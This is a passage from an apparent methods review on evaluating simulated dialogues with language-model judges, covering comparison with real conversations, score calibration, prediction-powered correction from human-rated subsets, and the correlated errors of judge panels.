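*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports both a judge's ratings of simulated therapy and its resemblance to real sessions. The paper presents ALLY, a simulator whose clients can become guarded or annoyed when the counsellor pushes too hard. The counsellor has to notice this from the conversation, repair the relationship and adjust the plan.

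The reference was RealCBT, which contains transcripts of 76 public videos demonstrating cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers matched each real session with generated sessions whose clients had similar problems, and did the same for five existing synthetic datasets. GPT-6 Luna labelled every counsellor turn with one of eight strategies. For each quarter of the session, the researchers measured how closely the generated mix of strategies matched the real one, with 1 meaning identical proportions. GPT-6 Luna also rated counselling quality from 0 to 6.

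| Dataset | Similarity to real counsellors' strategies | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| ALLY | 0.823 | 4.84 |
| MAGneT | 0.742 | 2.92 |
| CACTUS | 0.737 | 3.80 |
| Graph2Counsel | 0.703 | 3.79 |
| SimPsyDial | 0.656 | 3.38 |
| MIRROR | 0.598 | 3.65 |

ALLY came first on both measures. Among the other five datasets, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.1, though five is too few to conclude much). MAGneT was second in resemblance but last in the judge's ratings, so either measure alone would give an incomplete picture of it. A counsellor can use strategies in realistic proportions but carry them out badly. A judge may also give low ratings for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as MAGneT's average of 76 words per turn.

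Without a rating for the real sessions, we can't tell whether 4.84 is above or below what this judge would give real counsellors. The ratings may also be biased, because GPT-6 Luna both wrote and judged ALLY's sessions. Chai and colleagues therefore repeated the ratings and strategy labels with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, and ALLY still came first.

The study also compared emotional tone using a word list, which doesn't need a judge. The similarity score is 100 / (1 + average error / spread), where the spread is the range covered by the middle half of the real sessions. ALLY's counsellors scored between 51 and 54 on the three dimensions of emotion, the highest of the six datasets. Real sessions differ from each other too, so they wouldn't score 100 against each other. If the values follow a bell curve, real sessions paired at random would score about 54, so ALLY may already be close to the level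 of real counsellors. A generator whose sessions all had exactly the average tone would score about 63, because comparing individual pairs rewards being typical, as in the refund example.

ALLY scored 49.1 on how positive or negative the clients sounded, behind Graph2Counsel's 55.0. Chai and colleagues suggest that the demonstration videos contain few ruptures, and therefore fewer negative remarks from clients. The judge found some difficulty in the relationship in 124 of ALLY's 228 sessions, but in at most 18 sessions of any other dataset. ALLY may therefore have lost points for including difficulties that occur in ordinary therapy but seldom in demonstrations.

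Twenty licensed therapists rated a sample of ALLY's ruptures and repairs for plausibility and appropriateness, and the average ratings were between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5. These ratings are useful outside evidence, but the therapists didn't rate real episodes for comparison.

### Whose conversations are they?

Real conversations show what people do, which isn't always what a developer wants. The meetings that Kamoi and colleagues used contain interruptions, evasive answers and off-topic remarks. A simulator of such meetings should reproduce these, but an assistant taking part in one shouldn't. Real conversations are therefore best suited as a reference for simulated people. For an assistant or counsellor, similarity to real practice indicates quality only if the real practice was good.

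A reference also represents only the users whose conversations it includes. For realsim, Liu and colleagues kept English conversations with at least four turns on one task. This leaves out users who left after a bad first answer, so the remaining users may be more patient than users in general. The researchers also warn that the conversations may not represent how people use chatbots now, and recommend that developers use recent conversations from their own service.

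The choice of reference can change the direction of a simulator's measured error. In the study by Hathidara and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet used a more varied vocabulary than the real users in the ClariQ collection but a less varied one than those in QULAC. Message length also depends on the reference, since real users averaged about 21 words per message in realsim and 12.8 in AutoSim's search conversations. A simulator that averaged 21 words would match the real users' average in realsim but be much too wordy by AutoSim's reference.

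Real and simulated users can have the same task but know different things. In one realsim conversation, a user wanted a diagnosis for a patient with diabetes, a high fever and five days of coughing. The short summary given to UserLM mentioned only analysing a case and getting a diagnosis, so UserLM invented a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. Some of the measured difference between real and simulated users therefore comes from details the summary left out.

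A simulator may also have been trained on the reference conversations. UserLM was trained on WildChat, which supplied part of realsim's conversations, and Liu and colleagues expected this to help it. The implementation of UserLM retried any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which partly explains why its messages were short. In ConvApparel, both data-based simulators had access to real conversations from the same collection as the reference. A fairer test would use conversations that were recorded after the simulator's training and kept out of its prompt.

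### A realistic crowd of unconvincing people

Simulated conversations can resemble real ones on average and still be unbelievable individually. In one test, Kamoi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to reproduce human faults. Its average scores of 4.6 for consistency and 4.5 for collaborativeness were fairly close to the real speakers' 5.2 and 5.7, but its conversations contained far too many misunderstandings. In one simulated academic meeting, a professor corrects a misunderstanding about a technical proposal, and another participant immediately repeats the same misunderstanding.

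The two ConvApparel simulators that used real data were closer to people on most features, yet a trained classifier still recognised nearly all their conversations as simulated. A simulator can match the mix of greetings, questions and refusals in real conversations and still get the wording or order wrong.

Zhou and colleagues show that adding a fault to a simulator can improve its match with real users by partly cancelling out another error. Their normal simulator kept talking for longer than real users did. When they made it stop early, before it had properly checked the assistant's work, its session length and mix of actions moved closer to those of real users, and the corresponding scores rose.

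Population measures can also miss a fault that affects only some users. The mix of actions identified the faulty population perfectly when every simulated user approved broken work, but no population measure did better than guessing when only half of the users did.

Zhou and colleagues check each simulated session against the real session it is based on. They test whether the simulated user keeps the same goal, requirements and way of judging the work, but allow the user's replies to differ when the assistant is different. This can catch a simulated user who sounds ordinary but asks for the wrong product. However, when the researchers deliberately changed the user's goal, their best measure scored the unchanged version higher in only 67% of pairs, counting ties as half, so a single session can still be hard to assess.

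### The judge returns as a labeller

Words can be counted without a judge, but deciding whether "fine, whatever" is positive feedback requires one. In realsim, a GPT-5 model labels intent, feedback and identity and lists what users seem to know. ConvApparel and ALLY also use language models for some of their labels. With real conversations as a reference, the judge makes narrower decisions instead of giving a general opinion. These decisions are easier to check, but the result still depends on the judge making them correctly.

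Liu and colleagues checked the model's labels by annotating 90 conversations themselves, 30 real and 60 simulated. For intent, the model found 88% of the labels that people had assigned, and 77% of the labels it assigned were correct. For personal information, it made 21 errors in 540 decisions. Negative feedback is one of the behaviours that matter most when a chatbot fails, but the model predicted only 15 cases of it, too few for a good test.

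Errors that affect real and simulated users equally may do little harm to the comparison, but unequal errors can make the two sets look different when they aren't. Suppose 20% of turns in both sets contain positive feedback. The judge detects all of it in the simulated turns, where users write "That's wonderful, thank you!", but only half of it in the real turns, where users write "k nice". The labels then show 20% for simulated users and 10% for real ones, a total variation distance of 0.10 when the true distance is 0. A judge that detects explicit feelings more easily than implied ones would make this kind of error.

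The problem is larger when a judge scores similarity directly. Hathidara and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the assistant and changed only the judge, and average similarity to the real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. Two papers that used the same real conversations but different judges could therefore report very different scores for the same simulator.

To check whether the language-model judge's error rates differ between real and generated conversations, researchers can have people label a sample of both without telling them which are real, then compare the judge's labels with theirs and report its error rates separately for each set. The sample should include extra cases of rare behaviour, such as complaints.

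## How can real data correct a judge's scores?

A judge that scores conversations a point too high can still be useful if researchers can estimate the error. They can have it score real conversations as well as simulated ones, test it on a few conversations that people have already rated, or ask people to rate a random sample of the new conversations. These methods correct different errors, so the right choice depends on what the researchers want to claim.

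### The same judge for real and simulated conversations

The cheapest method needs no human ratings. Researchers have one judge score real and simulated conversations with the same prompt, then report the difference between the two averages.

Jeong and colleagues tested their judge of human-like style by having it score both real and generated chat messages. Real messages averaged 4.07 and generated ones 2.94, a gap of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). The 2.94 would be hard to interpret alone, because readers wouldn't know how this judge scores real messages.

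Raw scores also depend heavily on the judge. Hathidara and colleagues asked judges whether a simulated user seemed human, yes or no. The same simulator had a pass rate of about 0.8 with some judges and above 0.95 with others. They suggest having each judge rate real users in the same way, because the real users' pass rate shows whether 0.8 is a good result from that judge.

Over many conversations, the noise in a judge's scores mostly averages out, which leaves score = quality + bias. The difference between two sets of conversations is then:

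difference in scores = difference in quality + difference in bias

The bias cancels only if it is equal in both sets. Suppose a judge favours explicit content, and its bias is 0.8 times the share of feelings that the speaker states outright. In this invented example, the simulated speakers state far more of their feelings:

| | True quality | Explicit share | Bias | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
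| Real conversations | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| Simulated conversations | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 4.36 |

The real conversations are 0.2 points better, but the judge scores them 0.2 points lower. A weaker bias could also reverse the order. The explicit shares differ by 0.5, so any multiplier above 0.4 outweighs the true 0.2-point difference.

The scores themselves can't reveal the mistake, since an unbiased judge would also give 4.16 and 4.36 if the simulated conversations really were better.

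*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and a judge marked each answer right or wrong without the answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The confidence interval ran from 7.9 to 17.3 points behind, so the wrong result looked certain.

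Some errors are proportional rather than a fixed number of points, and these can distort the difference between two counts while leaving their ratio unchanged. In the meetings and debates that Kamoi and colleagues studied, o4-mini marked about 36% as many interruptions as people did. Suppose it marks the same share in real and simulated conversations, and that there are 30 interruptions in the real ones and 10 in the simulated ones. It would report about 10.8 and 3.6. The difference shrinks from 20 to about 7, but the real conversations still have three times as many interruptions.

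### Putting judges on one scale

Even in a fair comparison with real conversations, the size of the gap depends on how the judge uses the scale. A half-point gap means something different for a judge that gives mostly 7s than for one that uses the whole scale. Züfle and colleagues therefore propose running every new judge on the same anchor set, a small group of conversations with known human scores. The researcher then uses the results to convert the judge's other scores to the human scale.

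The simplest conversion matches the mean and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. If *c* is the judge's raw score, the calibrated score is:

t(c) = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (c − judge mean)

Suppose the judge's scores for the anchor set have a mean of 7.0 and an SD of 0.5, while the human scores have a mean of 6.0 and an SD of 1.0. A raw score of 7.5 is one SD above the judge's mean, so it becomes 7.0, which is one SD above the human mean. A raw score of 6.5 becomes 5.0. The conversion also doubles the judge's random errors, so a run-to-run change of 0.2 becomes 0.4.

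Züfle and colleagues tested anchor sets of different sizes on the CANDOR conversations between strangers. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of human and calibrated scores for conversations outside the anchor set. Without calibration, the distance was about 0.70.

| Conversations in the anchor set | Chosen at random | Chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
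| 32 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The researchers searched 1,000 possible sets and kept the one that worked best for the other judges. The search helped most when sets had eight conversations. They chose 32 conversations as a compromise between noise and cost, and they provide a fixed set for others to use. Matching the lowest and highest scores instead made the distance larger than with no calibration, probably because one or two unusual conversations can determine the whole conversion.

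A small anchor set leaves the conversion uncertain. If the judge's scores and the human scores each roughly follow a bell curve and are only weakly correlated, the ratio of their SDs has a standard error of about 18% with 32 randomly chosen conversations, so the multiplier of 2 in the example could easily be 1.6 or 2.4. The standard error would be about 38% with eight conversations and 9% with 128.

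The researchers then applied the CANDOR conversions to the 200 flight-booking calls, which average about five minutes rather than 34. The table shows how far apart the judges' score distributions were. The last column uses a conversion fitted to minimize the Wasserstein distance on the anchor set.

| Criterion | Raw scores | Mean and SD matched | Distance minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
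| Sounding human | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Handling the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Calibration made the distances between judges roughly 3 to 10 times smaller, so their scores for the calls were now on similar scales. But this doesn't show that the scores were any closer to people's. Converting every score to a 7 would reduce the distance between judges to zero, but the scores would be useless because they would no longer distinguish one call from another.

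Applying one conversion to three criteria is also risky. Züfle and colleagues had to do this because CANDOR has only an overall success score. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall rating by 18% of the scale and overestimated how human the agent seemed by about three times as much, so the same conversion could not correct both ratings.

### Why calibration can't repair a ranking

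Any two calibrated scores keep the order of the raw ones:

t(a) − t(b) = (human SD / judge SD) × (a − b)

The ratio is positive, so if the judge gave *a* the higher score, *a* stays higher. Züfle and colleagues chose conversions that increase with the judge's score so that calibration can't lower the judge's rank correlation with people, but this means it can't raise it either. On the booking calls, the judges that did worse than choosing the shorter call still do worse after calibration.

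Here is an extreme example with the same means and SDs as before:

| Conversation | People | Judge, raw | Judge, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7.0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7.5 | 7 |

The calibrated scores are 5, 6 and 7, the same as the human scores, so the Wasserstein distance is zero. But the judge still ranks the best conversation last and the worst first. In the earlier example, calibration would also leave the simulated conversations scored above the real ones, since 4.36 is higher than 4.16.

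A calibrated 7 therefore doesn't mean that people would give that conversation a 7. If the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores is 0.3, the best linear prediction multiplies the conversion's slope by 0.3. The predicted human score for a raw 7.5 is then 6.3 instead of 7.0. These predictions cluster too closely around the average, which probably explains why formulas fitted to individual scores matched the human distribution less well in the CANDOR test.

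### Correcting the average from a rated subset

To estimate what people would say about a new set of dialogues, researchers can ask them to rate a random part of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average, the method is closely related to the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used:

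corrected mean = judge's mean for all dialogues − (judge's mean in the subset − people's mean in the subset)

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 simulated dialogues an average score of 4.3. People rate a random 100 of them and average 3.7, while the judge averages 4.4 on the same 100. The judge's scores are therefore 0.7 points too high, and the corrected mean is 4.3 − 0.7 = 3.6. This is slightly below the people's 3.7 because, going by the judge's scores, the 100 dialogues were a little better than the rest. The original formula averages the judge's scores over only the dialogues that people didn't rate, which would change the result by less than 0.01.

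Nobody has to know why the judge is generous, and its bias can differ from one dialogue to the next. But the 0.7 is itself an estimate from 100 dialogues, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty:

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / rated dialogues + variance of its scores / unrated dialogues)

Suppose the human ratings and the judge's scores both have an SD of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.7. The corrected average then has an interval of about ±0.13, compared with ±0.16 from the 100 human ratings alone. The judge's raw average of 4.3 would have the narrowest interval, ±0.04, but would be the least accurate of the three estimates. Subtracting the 0.7 correction from every score and analysing the results as 2,000 human ratings would also wrongly keep the ±0.04 interval.

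When the judge has already scored 2,000 dialogues, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of human ratings. Increasing the human ratings from 100 to 400 narrows the interval from ±0.13 to ±0.07. Keeping 100 human ratings and having the judge score 20,000 dialogues narrows it only to ±0.12.

### When the judge is too weak to help

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone, because its errors add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

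corrected mean = people's mean in the subset + λ × (judge's mean for the other dialogues − judge's mean in the subset)

With λ = 1, this is the original method. With λ = 0, it ignores the judge and uses only the human ratings. The best weight is smaller when the judge is less closely related to people. These are the interval widths for the same 2,000 dialogues with different judges:

| Judge's correlation with people | 100 human ratings alone | Original correction | Best weight | Equivalent number of human ratings |
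|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ±0.16 | ±0.19 | ±0.15 | 109 |
| 0.7 | ±0.16 | ±0.13 | ±0.11 | 187 |
| 0.9 | ±0.16 | ±0.08 | ±0.08 | 434 |

The last column comes from a formula in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. If *n* is the number of dialogues that people rated, *N* the total number and ρ the judge's correlation with people, then:

equivalent human ratings = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

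A judge with a correlation of 0.7 can't quite double the value of the human ratings, however many dialogues it scores. In simulations, Arawjo found that a judge became worth using when the squared correlation (ρ²) reached about 0.4, and that below 0.2 it was hardly better than using no judge. By that standard, the judge in the emotional-support study by Heo and colleagues would have helped with ratings of suggestions (correlation 0.74, ρ² 0.55) but not with ratings of comforting (correlation 0.38, ρ² 0.14).

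Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system or condition, and the accompanying software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. If the judge and the people agree on all 30 dialogues, the formula treats the judge as free of error, although it could still be wrong about up to 10% of the others. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each condition, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low.

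### Choosing dialogues for people to rate

The correction is valid only if the rated dialogues are a random sample. If people skip the long or upsetting ones, the judge's error on those dialogues stays unknown. Developers can collect extra ratings of rare cases, such as complaints, but they have to give those ratings less weight when they calculate the average.

The sample also has to match the unit of the score. A hundred rated turns from five conversations contain much less information about the average conversation than a hundred rated conversations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates the standard method to handle a related mismatch in search engines, where people label single documents but the score describes the results of a whole query.

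Researchers must not use the same rated dialogues to improve the judge's prompt and to correct its scores. If they adjust the prompt to fix disagreements with those ratings, the judge will do better on these dialogues than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. They need a separate set of rated dialogues for improving the prompt.

The corrected mean can't be better than the human ratings used to correct it. If outside readers rate some of the dialogues, the corrected mean estimates the average rating such readers would give all of them. In ConvApparel, outside readers' ratings were a poor guide to how satisfied the real shoppers were.

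### Pass rates

For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can also borrow a correction from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly good items that it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly bad items that it fails:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

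Suppose a judge calls 70% of simulated patients realistic, and human ratings show that its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.6. The corrected rate is then (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 60%.

The denominator here is 0.5, so the correction doubles any error in the judge's pass rate. If the denominator were 0.1, the correction would multiply the error by ten. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has less random error than this method in large samples.

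With the older method, researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new system without collecting more human ratings, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on every system. Fiedler tried this on the biology questions. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the correction's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Reusing one correction for both models moved the estimate from 12.7 points in the wrong direction to 33.0.

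With separate labelled answers for each model, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Gemma was ahead, but the true difference was only 4.8 points, below the confidence interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler advises caution with any estimate when a judge is this weak.

### Correcting a comparison

In the example of explicit content, people would have to rate random subsets of both the real and the simulated conversations. If the judge's average bias in each subset exactly matched its average bias in the full set, the corrected scores would be 4.16 − 0.16 = 4.0 for the real conversations and 4.36 − 0.56 = 3.8 for the simulated ones, so the real conversations would again score higher.

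A single correction for both sets would fail. Subtracting the average bias of 0.36 from both scores gives 3.8 for the real conversations and 4.0 for the simulated ones, which puts the two sets in the wrong order.

Comparing two systems also takes more human ratings than estimating one system's average, because the corrections for both systems are uncertain. If each corrected mean has an interval of ±0.11, their difference has an interval of about ±0.16. In this example, 100 ratings per set would be just about enough to detect a true difference of 0.2.

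Arawjo uses artificial data to show how a biased judge can hide an improvement. A new prompt improved an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the simulated judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores for 60 practice sessions made the new version seem 0.08 points worse. Correcting them with 15 human ratings per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. However, the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated trials, so 15 ratings were often too few.

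The opposite error occurred with real data. Arawjo had six language-model judges score 860 essays, written on four topics by students learning English, and averaged their scores. The judges agreed fairly well with people (weighted kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the ratings of trained people showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

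With 30 human ratings per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference. Arawjo repeated the test with 300 random samples of essays, and it led to a false finding in 3.7% of them, the same rate as with the human ratings alone.

A judge's scores need correction even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several widely used measures. This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a small difference in bias becomes statistically significant.

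### Matching the correction to the claim

A developer who wants to report a judge's score can start from the sentence they hope to write:

| Claim | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| With this judge, simulated users score 1.1 points below real ones | The same judge's scores for both sets |
| Scores from two different judges are on a common scale | Both judges' scores for one anchor set, and evidence that the conversion holds for the new kind of conversation |
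| People would give these dialogues an average of 3.6 | Human ratings of a random subset |
| People would find simulator A more realistic than simulator B | Human ratings of a random subset from each simulator |
| This particular dialogue deserves a 4 | Human ratings of that dialogue |

The first claim is true even if the judge is biased, because it describes only the judge's scores. If the developer leaves out "with this judge", it becomes a claim about realism, and the scores support that claim only if the judge's bias is equal in both sets.

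None of the three methods makes the judge's score for a single dialogue trustworthy. After a correction of 0.7, the average may be right while one dialogue's score is still two points too high and another's is a point too low. A developer looking for the few conversations where a chatbot mishandled a crisis can use the judge's scores to decide which to read first, but a person still has to read the conversations to find the failures.

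## Do several judges do better than one?

Human ratings are expensive, so a developer may prefer to add language-model judges. Each judge scores the same conversation separately, and the software averages the scores or takes a majority vote. A panel can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it can't remove mistakes that all the judges make.

### What averaging removes

Suppose *k* judges are equally noisy, each with an error variance of s², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average score is then:

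variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five judges make independent errors (r = 0), their average has 0.20 of one judge's variance. With r = 0.6, it has 0.68. Adding more judges can never bring it below 0.60, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out. The same formula gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

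For five judges with r = 0.6, this is about 1.5.

Variance measures only the errors that change from one conversation to the next. A panel also has a bias, which is the average of its members' biases. If one judge is 0.2 points too generous and another is 1.4 points too generous, their average score is 0.8 points too high. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

In the Japanese counselling sessions, the four judges overrated the counsellors' overall quality by 1.17 to 1.93 points. Their average would have been 1.50 points too high, a larger error than Claude Opus 4.8 made alone. The average would also have rated GPT-4-turbo higher with the one-line instruction (4.45) than with the structured prompt (4.25), while the experts rated it higher with the structured prompt. A majority vote would not have matched the experts' order either, because only Gemini scored the structured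 prompt clearly higher.

### How similar are judges' mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

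Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because people disagreed about many of the items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Newer and more accurate judges can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge (71%).

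*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The table compares it with the other two studies.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 small open models with 2 prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
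| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different families, the usual advice, makes their errors less correlated. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

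Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six stronger ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. However, this panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A judge that guesses at random also makes independent errors, so independence alone doesn't make a panel more accurate.

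Very large panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of task as Kohli and found an effective number of about two. The panel reproduced the mix of answers that people gave about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this figure above 4.0.

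Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of panels of five or seven models by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points by replacing up to two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones. However, they needed human labels to find these replacements.

None of these panels judged whole conversations, so the exact correlations may not hold for them. Huang and colleagues did compare judges on dialogues, but they correlated the judges' scores, not their errors. Judges can agree because they are all correct, so these correlations don't measure how often judges are wrong together.

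Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these aren't 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. For one set of questions, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and found that in 28% of them, one side came out significantly better only when they counted every vote separately. The safe method is to combine the votes on each conversation, then count conversations.

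In the dental-coaching study, one coaching model came out ahead in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric. That count overstates the evidence because all 35 combinations used the same 200 scenarios. DeShong and colleagues found no metric on which the difference met their criterion.

### Small judges against a large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for panels, at a time when most evaluations relied on one large model such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, was less biased towards any one family and cost less than a seventh as much.

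Later results are less favourable, because a panel can beat one particular large judge and still lose to the best judge for the task:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical errors. The more stable of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what nine independent judges would have achieved.

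This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed human labels to identify the best judge. A developer without them could easily pick a worse one. And in SynthAVE, the panel did better than each of its members.

The clearest benefit of a panel is that the other judges can catch a fault that one judge misses. In the dental-coaching study, four of the five judges marked down the answers that trailed off into nonsense. A developer who had used only the fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, would have missed them.

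A plain average protects poorly against faulty judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that the bias of an averaged panel has no upper limit when some judges fail. A fixed scale limits the bias, but one faulty judge out of five can still shift the average by up to 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If four judges give 3, 3, 4 and 4 and a faulty one gives 10, the mean is 4.8 and the median is 4. The median stops working once most of the panel makes the same mistake.

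### What the Mixture-of-Judges mixes

The Mixture-of-Judges is a formula fitted to human ratings, not a panel of models as its name suggests. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) developed it in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* using UPHELD, a collection of 800 conversations written by professional script writers. The conversations average about 11 turns and cover matters such as cancelling a subscription, choosing a university course or following a recipe.

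Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3 received the start of a conversation and wrote the next turn, producing 30,715 continuations. Five people compared each continuation with the script writer's turn. They rated how closely the two matched in content (on five levels) and in style (on three), and whether the generated turn was a reasonable way to continue. The raters agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.33.

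The content and style ratings measure closeness to the script, so a good reply that takes the conversation elsewhere scores low. This favours automatic measures that compare two texts. Subasic and colleagues tested 12 of them. Four count shared words, four compare meaning using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and four use an LLM judge with different prompts.

To build the mixture, they trained models to predict the human rating of each continuation from its 12 scores. They tried linear regression, which gives each score a fixed weight; a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the weight of one score can depend on the others; and a support vector machine. They tested each model on the fifth of the data left out of training, and repeated this five times. The table shows correlations with the human ratings.

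| Measure | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, best prompt | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Judge, other three prompts | 0.23 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression on all 12 scores | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine on all 12 scores | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random forest on all 12 scores | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Subasic and colleagues report a gain of about 30%. The random forest improves on the best single measure by 9% for content and 49% for style, an average of 29%. It improves on the best judge prompt by 58% for content and 74% for style.

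The four judge scores differ only in their prompts, so none of this gain comes from using several judge models. For content, the random forest is 0.23 above the best judge prompt. Embedding similarity alone, which uses no judge and no training on human ratings, accounts for 0.18 of that gain. For style, it accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.26 gain, so most of the gain must come from combining the measures and fitting them to human ratings. Subasic and colleagues also found that the judge scores contributed less to the regression than the measures of meaning.

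The study didn't test a plain average of the 12 scores, so we can't separate the effect of combining scores from the effect of fitting any further. But the results on other conversations suggest that fitting matters a lot. When Subasic and colleagues applied the trained random forest to two other collections, its correlation for content fell to 0.23 and 0.32. Linear regression did better, at 0.50 and 0.58, but on the second collection the judge with its best prompt did about as well by itself (0.57).

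A single judge might also have done better on UPHELD with other prompts. In the published prompts, the judge mainly has to decide whether two turns convey the same information, which helps little in rating style. In one, the judge has to decide whether "the continuation" seems natural, but that prompt uses the label for the script writer's turn rather than the model's.

Rating whether a turn is reasonable comes closest to judging simulated dialogue, because the rater needs no script. No single measure had a correlation above 0.17 for this rating. The random forest's correlation was 0.52 on one collection but at most 0.18 on the other two. Most continuations were reasonable, which left little variation to predict.

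### What swapping the judge reveals

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) controlled how much a simulated person disclosed at each turn, from small talk to painful fears, and tested whether earlier disclosures changed how chatbots replied. A panel of three language models (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B) judged the replies for behaviours such as flattery and claiming to be a person.

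For yes-or-no labels, how much three judges improve on one depends on how independent their errors are. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If the three instead give one shared verdict on 56% of items and judge the rest independently, their errors have a correlation of 0.56 and the vote is right 84% of the time.

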